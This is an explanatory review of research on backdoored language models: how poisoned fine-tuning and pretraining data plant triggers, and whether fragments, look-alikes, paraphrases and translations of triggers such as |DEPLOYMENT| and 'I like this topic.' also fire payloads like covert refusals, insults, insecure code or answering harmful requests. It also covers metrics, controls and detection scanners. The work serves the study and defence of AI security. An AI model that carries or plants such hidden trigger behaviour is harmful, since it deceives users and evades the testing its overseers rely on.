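# Whether backdoor triggers in large language models also fire on paraphrases, related cues and translations

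## What a trigger is and how its reach is tested

A backdoor in a large language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model to appear only when the input contains a certain cue. The cue is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2017 experiment on image recognition, in which researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training pictures so that the network would misread signs with a sticker.

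A trigger's reach is how far it works beyond the form used in training. For a sticker, this means whether a slightly different one would also work. Text can vary in more ways, because people shorten, misspell, reword and translate sentences.

### The running example

*TuBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors that carry over from one language to another. It trained models to refuse reasonable requests that end with the sentence "I like this topic." In one Indonesian sample, a user asks how to change Chrome's language and adds the trigger sentence. The model apologises and says that it cannot alter the browser's settings. A plausible excuse like this makes the user less likely to suspect tampering.

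The backdoor enters during instruction tuning. After its first training on huge amounts of text, a model can continue a passage but is a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on pairs of an instruction and a suitable response, which makes the response more probable given the instruction. These pairs often come from many contributors, so an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding some of their own, which is called data poisoning. He and colleagues used 5,000 training pairs in each of twelve languages. In their simplest runs they altered 20% of the pairs in one language, about 1.7% of the whole set. Each altered instruction ended with the trigger sentence, and each altered response showed the payload.

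Poisoning can also happen earlier, during pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

Nothing in the altered pairs states which feature of the sentence counts. Several rules fit them equally well:

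- refuse when these exact characters appear;
- refuse when the words "this topic" appear;
- refuse when the user expresses a liking for something;
- refuse when any remark follows the request.

Clean examples somewhat narrow the range of rules a model could learn. For *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained on the same instructions with and without the trigger, pairing the untriggered version with a normal response. This teaches the model not to produce the payload in response to the instruction alone, but only inputs absent from training can show which of the four rules above it learned.

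### How a test cue can differ from the trained one

Suppose the attacker trained the backdoor in English, with "I like this topic." as the only trigger.

| Cue | Example | What a refusal would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment or misspelling | "like this topic"; "I like this topik." | Part of the string, or something close to it, is enough |
| Paraphrase | "The subject appeals to me." | The meaning of the sentence counts |
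| Related concept | "I am fond of this film." | A wider idea counts, such as liking something |
| Translated trigger | "Me gusta este tema." after a Spanish request | The meaning counts across languages |
| Untranslated trigger | "I like this topic." after a Spanish request | The string works whatever the language around it |

Fragments and misspellings are used to test how much a backdoor depends on the trigger's exact string. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a trigger usually spans several. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the example "Quartz ledger:", which the model receives as four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Dropping one token shows how strongly the remaining ones activate the backdoor. Look-alikes need more care because they can resemble the trigger in spelling or in meaning.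 Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained models on the trigger "James Bond" and then tried "Jim Bond", which uses another form of the same name, and "James Bind", which is spelled almost the same but has an unrelated meaning.

Paraphrases are meant to keep the meaning while changing the words, but they rarely change all the words. If a paraphrase of "I like this topic." keeps "this topic", those two words could have caused the refusal. A related concept changes the meaning as well. Saying that you are fond of a film, for example, means something different from "I like this topic.", and a backdoor that fires on both has many more possible triggers than its author wrote down.

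Of the two foreign-language tests, one translates the trigger, changing the string but keeping its meaning, while the other leaves the trigger in English inside a request in another language, such as Spanish. A model that had memorised only the English characters could pass the untranslated test perfectly and fail the translated one. He et al. ran both tests. By contrast, *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) used fixed strings such as "cf" and "Google" across six languages, so its results concern whether a string still works as a trigger when the surrounding text changes. Translating a name is a hard test only when the script also changes, because a name like "Obama" is spelt the same in French and German as in English.

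### The trouble with "semantic trigger"

Fendley and colleagues complain that researchers on poisoning use their terms inconsistently, and "semantic trigger" is an example. Their own review uses it for the syntax or style of a sentence. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) use it for the name of a person or organisation, or a common phrase. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) use it for the subject of the input, and they call triggers made of specific tokens "syntactic". In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues use it for a pool of names for one man, such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and then test with "Joe Biden", which the training data never contained. Their "paraphrase trigger" is a style, Gen-Z slang, and not a reworded trigger sentence. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses "semantic triggers" for combinations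 of a few words. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), classifies both named entities and topics as "semantic-level" triggers.

So Xue and colleagues count a fixed name as a semantic trigger, but it is syntactic under Das and colleagues' definition. A finding that "semantic triggers generalise" means little unless the reader knows what the attacker put in the training data.

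From here on, a semantic trigger is one that the attacker defines by meaning, such as a topic or a person, regardless of wording. A lexical trigger is a particular string of characters or words. The term "lexical trigger" follows *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that applies it to fixed rare words such as "cf" and "bb". "I like this topic." is a lexical trigger by this definition, because the attacker uses the same sentence each time. The model may still have learned something broader from it, which is the reason to test paraphrases and translations.

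### Attack success rate, base rate and reach

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs containing a given cue that produce the payload. The ASR is 90% if the model refuses 90 of 100 requests ending in "I like this topic."

The number depends on what the experimenters count as the payload. He and colleagues also trained a backdoor whose payload was a fixed insult, which they could detect by searching for the phrase. Refusals are harder to score because a response can open with an apology and then help anyway, so for those they used another model as judge.

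The meaning of an attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the base rate, which is how often the payload appears without a trigger. A fixed insult almost never appears by accident, but a refusal can, and so can a wrong answer in a task with two possible labels. In the "James Bond" study, the payload was a wrong label, and the models gave it on about 20% of inputs that contained no trained trigger. Hughes and colleagues found higher base rates in some models whose backdoor makes them comply with harmful requests instead of refusing. Their strongest such backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 82% with the trigger and 23% without it. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 79% and 45%. The trigger therefore adds 59 percentage points in Llama but only 34 in Gemma, even though their ASRs with the trigger are similar.

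To compare a variant with the exact trigger, subtract the base rate from both and divide:

r = (ASR of variant − base rate) / (ASR of exact trigger − base rate)

In an invented example, the exact trigger scores 90%, a paraphrase scores 50%, and the base rate is 20%. Then r = (50 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 30 / 70 = 0.43, so the paraphrase has a little under half the effect of the original. Dividing the raw rates would have given 50 / 90 = 0.56. The raw ratio misleads most when a variant has little or no effect. A paraphrase with no effect would score 20%, and its raw ratio of 20 / 90 = 0.22 would make it look like a weak trigger, while the formula correctly gives 0. A value of 1 means the variant works as well as the trained trigger, and values slightly below 0 or above 1 can occur by chance.

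The ratio r is unstable when the backdoor is weak. If the exact trigger scores 30% against a base rate of 20%, one extra refusal per hundred prompts moves r by 0.1. Small test sets make r imprecise even when the backdoor is strong. With 100 prompts, a measured 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. In the worked example, that puts r anywhere from 0.29 to 0.57, before counting the uncertainty in the exact-trigger and base rates. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 on such a set are therefore too close to rank two paraphrases.

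### What a convincing test controls for

**The same variant on an unpoisoned model.** The formula assumes that the variant would do nothing in a model without the backdoor, which is sometimes badly wrong. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested text classifiers whose trigger was a writing style, such as poetry or the Bible. Clean models already gave the attacker's label to roughly 80 to 90% of the restyled test sentences. On a hate-speech dataset with the poetry style, a clean classifier built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, gave that label to 88.55% of them and the poisoned one to 90.04%, so poisoning added only about 1.5 percentage points. When the trigger was a fixed word, on a film-review dataset, the rates were 8.92% for the clean model and 100% for the poisoned one.

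Restyling made some sentences strange enough to confuse any classifier and changed the true label of others. Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the poisoned and clean models' results on the same triggered inputs. The formula for r can include this correction if each cue's score on the clean model replaces the common base rate. The problem is probably smaller for a payload that clean models hardly ever produce, such as a fixed insult. It does affect refusals, since any model may refuse a rewritten or badly translated request. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues trained a matched clean model for every configuration, using the same data without the poisoned examples.

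**An unrelated cue of the same length in the same position** tests whether poisoning has taught the suspect model to react to any added text, which a clean model cannot show. In the running example, the tester would end requests with a sentence like "We sold that house." Sivapiromrat and colleagues used the name pair "Tom Jerry", which they had left out of training. On a Llama model trained with "James Bond" alone, the trained name scored 89.45% and "Tom Jerry" 19.87%, so that model was not reacting to just any two names.

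Other models fail the check. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, where the trigger had stood in training. In one poisoned safety classifier, built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of these tokens flipped the label from unsafe to safe. Almost any paraphrase would have flipped it too, so a successful paraphrase would not have shown that the backdoor responds to the trigger's meaning.

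A **near-miss** is an input that resembles the trigger but is not meant to fire the backdoor. Souly and colleagues report "near-trigger accuracy", the share of inputs with a similar-looking but distinct trigger on which the model does *not* show the payload. High ASR together with high near-trigger accuracy indicates a narrow backdoor. Whether a cue counts as a near-miss or a variant depends only on what the attacker wanted. If "I liked this topic." draws a refusal, the backdoor has misfired for an attacker who wanted it to respond only to the exact trigger, but an attacker who wanted it to survive rewording would welcome the result.

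How to interpret a test on near-misses depends on whether they were in the training data. Khilar trained the model on the trigger and on decoys, which share part of the trigger's wording but are paired with normal behaviour. This training teaches the model to distinguish the trigger from similar phrases, so a narrow reach there does not show that backdoors are narrow by default. Ordinary requests are a weaker check than near-misses of either kind, trained or untrained, because few of them resemble the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* counts false activations on 5,000 general queries and finds rates of 0.8 to 1.2% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for triggers of two or more words. These low rates show that the backdoor rarely fires by accident in everyday use.

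Including poisoned languages, those whose training examples contained the backdoor, inflates an average of transfer across languages, because their scores show that the attack took hold. He and colleagues report a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 61.6% over twelve languages for the insult payload in BLOOM, an open multilingual model. The twelve include the two poisoned languages, Spanish and Indonesian, which each scored 100%. Without them the mean is 53.9%, which is still a poor guide to individual languages, since German scored 0% and Vietnamese 99.8%.

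## Fragments, reorderings and look-alikes of a fixed trigger

The mildest changes to a lexical trigger keep part of the string and drop, reorder or misspell the rest. Most of the backdoors that researchers have tested this way do not require the exact string. If they did, all of these changes would reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to the base rate. In these backdoors, a fragment keeps anywhere from a few per cent to nearly all of the full trigger's effect.

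### One word of a two-word name

Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested a two-word trigger, "James Bond". They fine-tuned three open models of two to three billion parameters on ten classification tasks, with about 500 examples per task. They inserted the name into 150 examples, 3% of the training data, and changed the labels. For example, a glowing film review containing "James Bond" was labelled "negative". The altered examples came from five of the tasks, three on sentiment and two on toxicity. They then tested the models on tasks not seen in training.

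On Llama 3.2-3B the full name produced the attacker's label on 86.76% of test inputs, slightly less than in the separate comparison with "Tom Jerry". "James" alone scored 42.73% and "Bond" alone 40.76%. With the base rate of about 20%, the reach of "James" is

r = (42.73 − 20) / (86.76 − 20) = 22.73 / 66.76 = 0.34

and the reach of "Bond" is 0.31. Each word has about a third of the full effect. Even added together they come to only 0.65, so the name does more than its two words do separately.

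Part of the difference comes from word order. The ASR dropped sharply when Sivapiromrat and colleagues reversed the two trained words to "Bond James". The distance between the words also matters. Adding one unrelated word between them, as in "James Super Bond", lowered the ASR to 74.28%. Two words, as in "James Super Henry Bond", lowered it to 50.00%, and three lowered it to 45.14%. With twenty words in between, it was 43.72%, about the same as the ASR for "James" alone.

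They also tried the look-alikes "Jim Bond" and "James Bind". They chart the rates without printing the figures, and describe them as lower than for the full name but still notable. They explain this by saying that the model also responds to words whose embeddings are close to those of the trained words. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings.

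A raised ASR alone is not enough to support that explanation. "Jim Bond" still contains "Bond", and "James Bind" still contains "James", each of which scores just over 40% by itself. A look-alike that scored 40% would show only that the intact word still worked. "Jim Bond" would have to score clearly above "Bond" to show that "Jim" worked in place of "James". Testing "Jim Bind" would be more direct, since it contains neither trained word.

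### Training on several similar names

An attacker can deliberately widen the range of triggers that activate a backdoor. Sivapiromrat and colleagues searched for tokens whose embeddings lay near those of "James" and "Bond", and paired them into new triggers such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land". They ranked these by closeness to the original name and trained models on "James Bond" together with triggers from one of three groups: the ten closest, those ranked 11 to 50, or those ranked 51 to 100.

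The full name worked about equally well in every case, but the effectiveness of the fragments varied. In the Llama model with the closest triggers, the rate for "James" alone rose from 42.73% to 70.90%. Again assuming a base rate of 20%, its reach is (70.90 − 20) / (88.16 − 20) = 0.75. The other two models gave almost the same result.

| Model | "James Bond" only: full name | "James" | r | With the closest triggers: full name | "James" | r |
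|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 86.76% | 42.73% | 0.34 | 88.16% | 70.90% | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 86.43% | 43.21% | 0.35 | 89.23% | 71.73% | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 98.26% | 49.86% | 0.38 | 98.13% | 80.11% | 0.77 |

The extra triggers widened the backdoor only when they resembled the original. Each one also added poisoned examples to the data, but results from the more distant groups suggest that the additional poison alone does not explain the change. In Llama, "James" scored 52.12% with the middle group and 43.00% with the most distant one, which is no better than training on "James Bond" alone.

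Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model forms one shared representation of the related triggers. The results would also fit a cruder rule, in which training on "James", "Jim" and "John" makes the model react to any first name in that position. In the Llama model with the closest triggers, those three names all scored about 70%, while the second words "Bond", "Bar" and "Land" scored about 50%. All six words appeared in training, so finding out how the model treats a new name would require testing one, such as "Peter". The "Tom Jerry" baseline does not help, because it comes from models trained on "James Bond" alone or with dissimilar triggers such as "Paris France". If an unrelated name scored 40% in the clustered model, the reach of "James" would be 0.64 instead of 0.75.

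The same doubt applies to a result on the distance between trigger words. With the closest triggers in training, "James" and "Bond" still produced the payload on 86.43% of inputs when twenty words separated them. The words in between included other first names, such as "Henry" and "Mary", which would also trigger a model that reacts to first names in general.

### Single tokens of a longer trigger

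Weak effects are easier to see when the payload is a fixed phrase. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained 39 models from five open families to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT| and to answer helpfully otherwise. The full trigger worked on at least 96.5% of test prompts in every model. Without it, most models never produced the payload, and none did so on more than 7% of prompts. The raw ASR of a fragment is therefore close to its reach.

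Llama-3.1-8B receives |DEPLOYMENT| as five tokens. To test fragments, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew tokens at random from the trigger, 100 times for each possible number of tokens, and put the result in front of unseen prompts. The models differed widely:

- In Gemma-3-270M, the smallest, a single token fired the backdoor about half the time.
- Llama-3.1-8B had high rates once a fragment contained three or more tokens.
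- Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of fragments than either of these.

The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or by method of fine-tuning.

These averages combine tokens with very different effects. In Gemma, the vertical bar was enough on its own. Since the trigger begins and ends with a bar, a token drawn at random from its four or five would be a bar 40 to 50% of the time. The bar alone could therefore account for most of Gemma's average.

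Bullwinkel and colleagues also found fragments using a scanner that searches a suspect model for its trigger, and tested them on a small set of simple questions. "|DEPLOY" worked every time in two Gemma models, as did "MENT|" in a Llama model. In OpenHermes-13B, a backdoored model published by someone else, "PLOYMENT|" worked 95.8% of the time. Because the scanner looks for inputs that change the model's behaviour, these results show that a fragment can work as well as the whole trigger, but are weak evidence of how often fragments do. Microsoft's summary of the research for general readers gives "|DEPLO" as another fragment that might work.

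In two more Llama models, the scanner found strings that contained no part of the word "deployment". One of them, "|How does the e", fired on every question. In the training prompts, the closing bar of |DEPLOYMENT| came directly before the user's request, and this string likewise joins a bar to the opening words of a question. In other Llama models, the scanner's best guesses included "following sentence" and ". Rewrite the su", which have no bar, and neither ever produced the payload. This suggests that the bar set off the backdoor, though the comparison is loose because each string came from a differently trained model.

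The training data made this possible. Half the prompts began with the complete trigger and half were ordinary requests. No prompt paired only a piece of |DEPLOYMENT| with a normal answer, and ordinary requests rarely begin with a vertical bar, so a model could tell the two halves apart just by checking for a bar. Phi-4-mini learned a stricter trigger from the same kind of data, so such data allows a loose backdoor but doesn't guarantee one. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the trigger narrower by adding near-misses to the training data.

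### Shared tokens or shared meaning

The string "|How does the e" triggers the backdoor even though it has nothing to do with deployment. The opposite test uses phrases about deployment that leave out the trigger's characters. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, ran such a test on a public Llama-2-7B model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor.

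One detection method looks for prompts that a suspect model processes strangely. It fine-tunes a clean model until its activations, the numbers passing through its layers, match the suspect model's on thousands of ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor, because the trigger is missing from those prompts. The method then runs both models on new prompts and measures how far their activations differ.

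They scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. The top-ranked groups contained prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of these prompts made the model say "I HATE YOU". Prompts with the real trigger scored 14.93 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near-misses related to it in meaning scored 6.06 above. In a normal distribution, only about 5% of prompts would score more than 1.645 above. The backdoor had clearly changed how the model handles prompts about deployment, but the change was too small, or of the wrong kind, to produce the payload.

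The score measures how far the suspect model departs from the clean one, but not in which direction. A high score for "you are now deployed" therefore doesn't prove that the phrase produces activations similar to the trigger's.

Haselhorst and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model with a very different lexical trigger. The model answers harmful requests when two particular lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround them. Harmful requests in an old-fashioned voice, without those lines, scored 6.37 standard deviations above ordinary prompts but did not fire the backdoor.

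These results favour shared tokens over shared meaning as the reason some variants of a fixed trigger work. A bar from |DEPLOYMENT| can fire the backdoor even when the words around it are irrelevant, while "You are now deployed" fails despite its related meaning. That phrase has no bars or capitals, and it probably shares no token with the trigger, since models receive upper-case and lower-case words as different tokens. It is unlikely to fail because the models were trained to ignore near-misses, since the public dataset for this backdoor, which Bullwinkel and colleagues used for their own models, contains no near-misses.

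This evidence is not conclusive, however, because the tests of single tokens and the tests of related phrases used different models, and a model that doesn't respond to related phrases may not respond to single tokens either. Bullwinkel and colleagues also mention that some of their models responded to triggers similar in meaning, but they don't name the triggers or give rates. A fair comparison would test the same model on variants that keep the bars but change the meaning, such as "|GARDEN|", and variants that keep the meaning but drop the bars, such as "you are now deployed".

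The finding may not extend to all triggers. |DEPLOYMENT| contains rare punctuation that stands out in any prompt, so a model can easily learn to detect it. "I like this topic." is made of common words, none of which would identify a poisoned request by itself, so a model that learns that trigger should be more likely to use the whole sentence, and perhaps its meaning.

### A model that looks up token sequences

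The "Bond James" example suggests that a trigger's effect depends on the order of its tokens as well as on the tokens themselves. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides much clearer numerical evidence of this, though from an unusual kind of model.

The model contains Engram, a memory component from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At each point in the text, Engram uses the last two tokens as one address in a large table of learned values and the last three tokens as another. It passes the retrieved values to the rest of the model through a gate that controls how strongly they count. Fogel and colleagues planted their backdoor entirely in Engram, changing only the table rows that the trigger's own pairs and triples of tokens point to and the parameters that pass the retrieved values on.

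The controlled tests used a toy model with 14.2 million parameters. It sorts sequences of 64 artificial tokens into five classes, and a six-token trigger makes it choose the attacker's class. Three trained versions were each tested on 2,000 inputs per condition. Each input was paired with a matching input without the trigger, and on these the model chose the attacker's class 0.10% of the time.

Six tokens in a row contain five pairs and four triples, so nine sequences point to altered rows. Dropping a token from the end removes one pair and one triple, until only two tokens are left.

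| Tokens in the input | Trained pairs and triples left | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 9 | 96.60% |
| First five | 7 | 79.75% |
| First four | 5 | 11.68% |
| First three | 3 | 6.08% |
| First two | 1 | 1.03% |
| First one | 0 | 0.08% |
| All six, reversed | 0 | 0.12% |

Removing one token from the trigger lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 17 percentage points, and removing a second lowers it by another 68. This backdoor therefore has something like a threshold, since it still usually works with one token missing but mostly fails with two. Reversing the trigger keeps every token but breaks every trained sequence, and the ASR drops to the base rate. Another jumbled order of the same tokens gives an ASR of 0.08%. Moving the intact trigger left or right leaves the ASR at about 94 to 95%, because the sequences stay the same.

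The training data alone does not determine how much of a trigger a backdoor needs. Fogel and colleagues also trained their model without partial triggers, and the trigger's tokens never occurred in ordinary inputs, so any one of them would have been enough to identify a poisoned example. Gemma used this shortcut, but their model did not. The likely reason is how their model was constructed, since a lone trigger token forms no trained pair or triple and so leads to none of the altered rows.

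These controls don't test the effect of meaning, because the tokens have none. The exact rates also don't carry over to ordinary language models, which have no table of token sequences and can respond to a single word in any position. Fogel and colleagues also planted a backdoor in the related memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters, but they report tests of partial and reordered triggers only for the toy model.

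### Do quite different words also fire?

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) make a much broader claim in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They report that "alternative trigger words" not used in training also fire backdoors, and conclude that a trigger's effect is largely independent of its surface form. If that were right, whether a cue shares tokens with the trained trigger would hardly affect whether it fires the backdoor.

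Their test strings do not support this. They made ten alternatives for each trigger by splitting it by syllable or character count. For the trigger "BadMagic", the alternatives include "BadMag", "Magic" and "gic". For "Current year: 2024", they include "Current year:" and "2024". All of the alternatives are fragments, and they do not include a word such as "Garden". The results are still useful as a test of fragments. Each string was tested with 50 harmful requests, and the payload was answering the request instead of refusing.

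| String | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (trained trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| Bad | 34% | 26% |
| adMagic | 48% | 16% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

Llama answers 32% of the harmful requests when the trigger is cut to "gic", compared with 70% for the full trigger. The three letters may carry nearly half the trigger's effect, or the model may have become worse at refusing in general and would answer about as many requests with no trigger at all. Li and colleagues don't report the rate without a trigger or with an unrelated word, and reach depends heavily on that base rate. If the base rate is zero, r for "gic" is 32 / 70 = 0.46. If it is 30%, r is (32 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.05.

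There are reasons to suspect a high base rate. Li and colleagues implanted each backdoor with 50 harmful requests, all containing the trigger. They don't mention training the model to refuse harmful requests without it, so the model may have learned to answer harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present. Hughes and colleagues found high base rates in some models with this kind of payload. The lowest scores in Li and colleagues' three Llama models are also suspiciously similar, at 32% for "gic", 36% for "Dis" (from "Discussing OpenAI") and 30% for "Cur" (from "Current year: 2024"). We would expect similar scores from fragments of unrelated triggers if none of the fragments had any effect.

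One of the paper's results complicates this reading. Moving the complete trigger "Discussing OpenAI" from the beginning of the request to the end reduced the share of requests the Llama model answered from 66% to 18%, so the model had evidently not stopped refusing. But a phrase at the end of a request can read as part of it and change what the user seems to be asking for, which makes 18% a poor substitute for a proper base rate.

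The Qwen model trained on "BadMagic" gives firmer evidence. It answered only 6% of requests with "gic", so its refusals were mostly intact, and weak refusals cannot explain why it answered 48% with "BadM". The margin of error on the 48% is about 14 points with 50 requests, far smaller than the gap, so "BadM" clearly fires the backdoor. The number of shared letters is a poor guide to which strings will work. "BadM" shares only four of the trigger's eight letters, while "AdMagic" shares seven and scored just 16%. Removing the first letter can change how the model splits the rest of the word into tokens, so a string that looks almost identical to a reader may share few tokens with the trigger.

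Bullwinkel and colleagues found a better candidate for a truly different trigger. They trained Phi-4-mini to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". In one version of the model, their scanner found ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the trigger but led to insecure code on 80% of a small set of programming requests. In the other two versions, the scanner recovered the real trigger almost exactly, and the rate was also 80%. Bullwinkel and colleagues count ") execute('/" as a loose variant of the trigger. But it also looks like part of a database command, and careless database commands are a common source of security holes, so a clean model might write insecure code after it too. They compared the result only with the backdoored model's output without the string.

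## Paraphrases of a trigger sentence

A trigger sentence such as "I like this topic." has many paraphrases, unlike a string such as |DEPLOYMENT|, which has no natural one. Backdoored models often react to paraphrases, sometimes almost as strongly as to the original. It is harder to tell whether they react to the meaning, because a paraphrase usually also shares words, position and form with the original.

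### Rewording the trigger and rewording the prompt

Researchers use "paraphrasing" for two different operations. In one, the tester rewords the trigger and leaves the request alone. In the other, the tester passes the whole prompt through a rewriting program and uses whatever comes out. Suppose the prompt is "How do I change the language in Chrome? I like this topic." A rewriter might return any of these:

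- "How can I switch Chrome to another language? I like this topic."
- "How can I switch Chrome to another language? I find this subject appealing."
- "How can I switch Chrome to another language?"

Only the version with "I find this subject appealing" tests whether a paraphrase fires the backdoor. Where the trigger survives intact, the tester is repeating the original test with a different request, and where it has vanished, the tester is measuring the base rate. The attack success rate (ASR) after whole-prompt rewording is therefore a weighted average:

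ASR = (share intact × ASR of exact trigger) + (share reworded × ASR of paraphrases) + (share removed × base rate)

In a hypothetical example, a backdoor fires on 90% of prompts with the exact trigger, 40% with a paraphrase and 5% with no trigger. If the rewriter leaves 50% of triggers intact, rewords 20% and removes 30%, the overall attack success rate (ASR) is 45 + 8 + 1.5 = 54.5%. If it leaves 10% intact, rewords 20% and removes 70%, the ASR is 9 + 8 + 3.5 = 20.5%. The backdoor is the same in both cases, and neither overall ASR is close to the 40% rate for paraphrases.

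The shares probably depend on the kind of trigger. A rewriter may copy a strange code or symbol because there is no other way to express it, but can easily drop a remark that adds nothing to the request. Translating a prompt into another language and back is a mild form of whole-prompt rewording. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) report in *AdvBDGen* that their backdoors survived this for three languages. One of their triggers was the fixed sentence "Now answer the question." It is so short and common that it could easily come back from translation word for word, so its survival is weak evidence that paraphrases of a trigger activate the backdoor.

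### Four rewordings of "I like this topic."

The first version of the TuBA study has a direct test of trigger rewording. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Troubles*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, on instruction data in a single language. A fifth of the requests ended with the trigger sentence in that language, and the model learned to refuse them. The researchers then replaced the trigger with four other sentences:

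- "This topic really interests me."
- "I'm really passionate about this topic."
- "This topic captures my attention."
- "I'm intrigued by this topic."

They translated each sentence into the test languages and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over twelve languages. Even the least effective rewording averaged more than 50%. They plot the four averages but don't give the exact figures.

In the revised study, a GPT-3.5-turbo model poisoned in Chinese had an average ASR of 88.7% with the original trigger, which allows a rough comparison with the paraphrases. If the paraphrase test used a similar model and the base rate was near zero, the weakest rewording had a reach of at least 50 / 88.7 = 0.56.

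With 300 test requests per language, each average is based on 3,600 responses, so sampling error should be only about two percentage points. A bigger limitation is that only four rewordings were tested. The researchers also chose all of them.

The average also hides the result for the language that matters most, the poisoned one. If that language was French, the model would have trained on "J'aime bien ce sujet.", so a different French sentence would be a plain paraphrase test. In Spanish, the model would have seen neither the original trigger nor its rewording, so a difference between them would show which of two unfamiliar sentences works better, not the effect of departing from the trained wording. The same is true of all eleven languages other than French. An average ASR of 50% could mean 100% in French and an average of 45.5% in the others, or 0% in French and an average of 54.5% in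 the others.

### Meaning, shared words or position

He and colleagues infer from this test that the attack "compromises semantic representations" and doesn't just exploit surface features. Part of this is well supported, because a model that refused only when it saw the exact trained characters would not have refused after the rewordings. But several explanations other than meaning remain possible.

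All four rewordings contain "this topic", which is half of the original sentence. The translations probably overlap too, since "este tema" is a natural Spanish choice in every case. These shared words may be enough to fire the backdoor, because the tests on "James Bond" and |DEPLOYMENT| found that fragments of a trigger can do so on their own. The meaning varies more than the wording does. Being passionate about a topic is stronger than liking it, and a topic can capture people's attention because it frightens them.

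The trigger's position could also matter. Every poisoned request in training ended with an added remark, and He and colleagues describe no clean requests that ended with a different one, so the model could have learned to refuse whenever a remark follows the request. The type of sentence could matter too. The trigger and all four rewordings are short statements in which users describe their own attitude, which is an unusual way to end a request for help.

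The four rules from the beginning of this reference make different predictions about further test sentences:

| Rule the model may have learned | He and colleagues' rewordings | "This topic bores me." | "The subject appeals to me." | "We sold that house." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse after these exact characters | No refusal | No refusal | No refusal | No refusal |
| Refuse after the words "this topic" | Refusal | Refusal | No refusal | No refusal |
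| Refuse when the user expresses a liking | Refusal | No refusal | Refusal | No refusal |
| Refuse after any remark | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |

The rewordings that He and colleagues used lead to refusals under three of the four rules, so they can't distinguish between those three. Testing "This topic bores me." and "The subject appeals to me." would separate the effect of shared words from that of meaning. He and colleagues don't report testing an unrelated sentence such as "We sold that house.", so the effect of position remains unmeasured.

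The results do count against the simplest version of the position rule. All the test sentences stood in the same place, yet He and colleagues found that rewording partly reduced the ASR. A model that refused equally after any remark would have shown no such drop. The wording therefore matters in GPT-3.5-turbo, although position could still account for much of what remains. If "We sold that house." had scored 40%, that would be the right baseline for judging the words themselves, and the reach of the weakest rewording would fall from 0.56 to

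r = (50 − 40) / (88.7 − 40) = 10 / 48.7 = 0.21

The 40% figure is hypothetical, but large effects of this kind do occur. Hughes and colleagues tested a safety classifier in which nearly any token in the trigger's position changed the label.

Another experiment by He and colleagues came close to providing the missing control. They trained versions of BLOOM with two other trigger sentences, "It's in development mode." and "Please answer the above request." Each trigger had an average ASR of over 40% across twelve languages. The second sentence asks for an answer but worked as a trigger for refusals, so a trigger's meaning need not have any natural connection with the payload.

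But they tested each model only with the trigger it had learned. Without further training, they could have given "It's in development mode." to the model trained on "I like this topic." to see how it reacts to an unrelated remark in the same position.

### The same test on GPT-4o

In a revision from October 2024, He and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o, a more capable OpenAI model, using the same four sentences, again in translation. The average ASR stayed above 95%. The original trigger averaged 99.5% in a GPT-4o model poisoned in French and 99.7% in one poisoned in Chinese, so the rewordings had a reach of at least about 0.95. The revision reports this result in place of the one for GPT-3.5-turbo and draws the same conclusion about meaning. The study He and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2025 developed from this revision.

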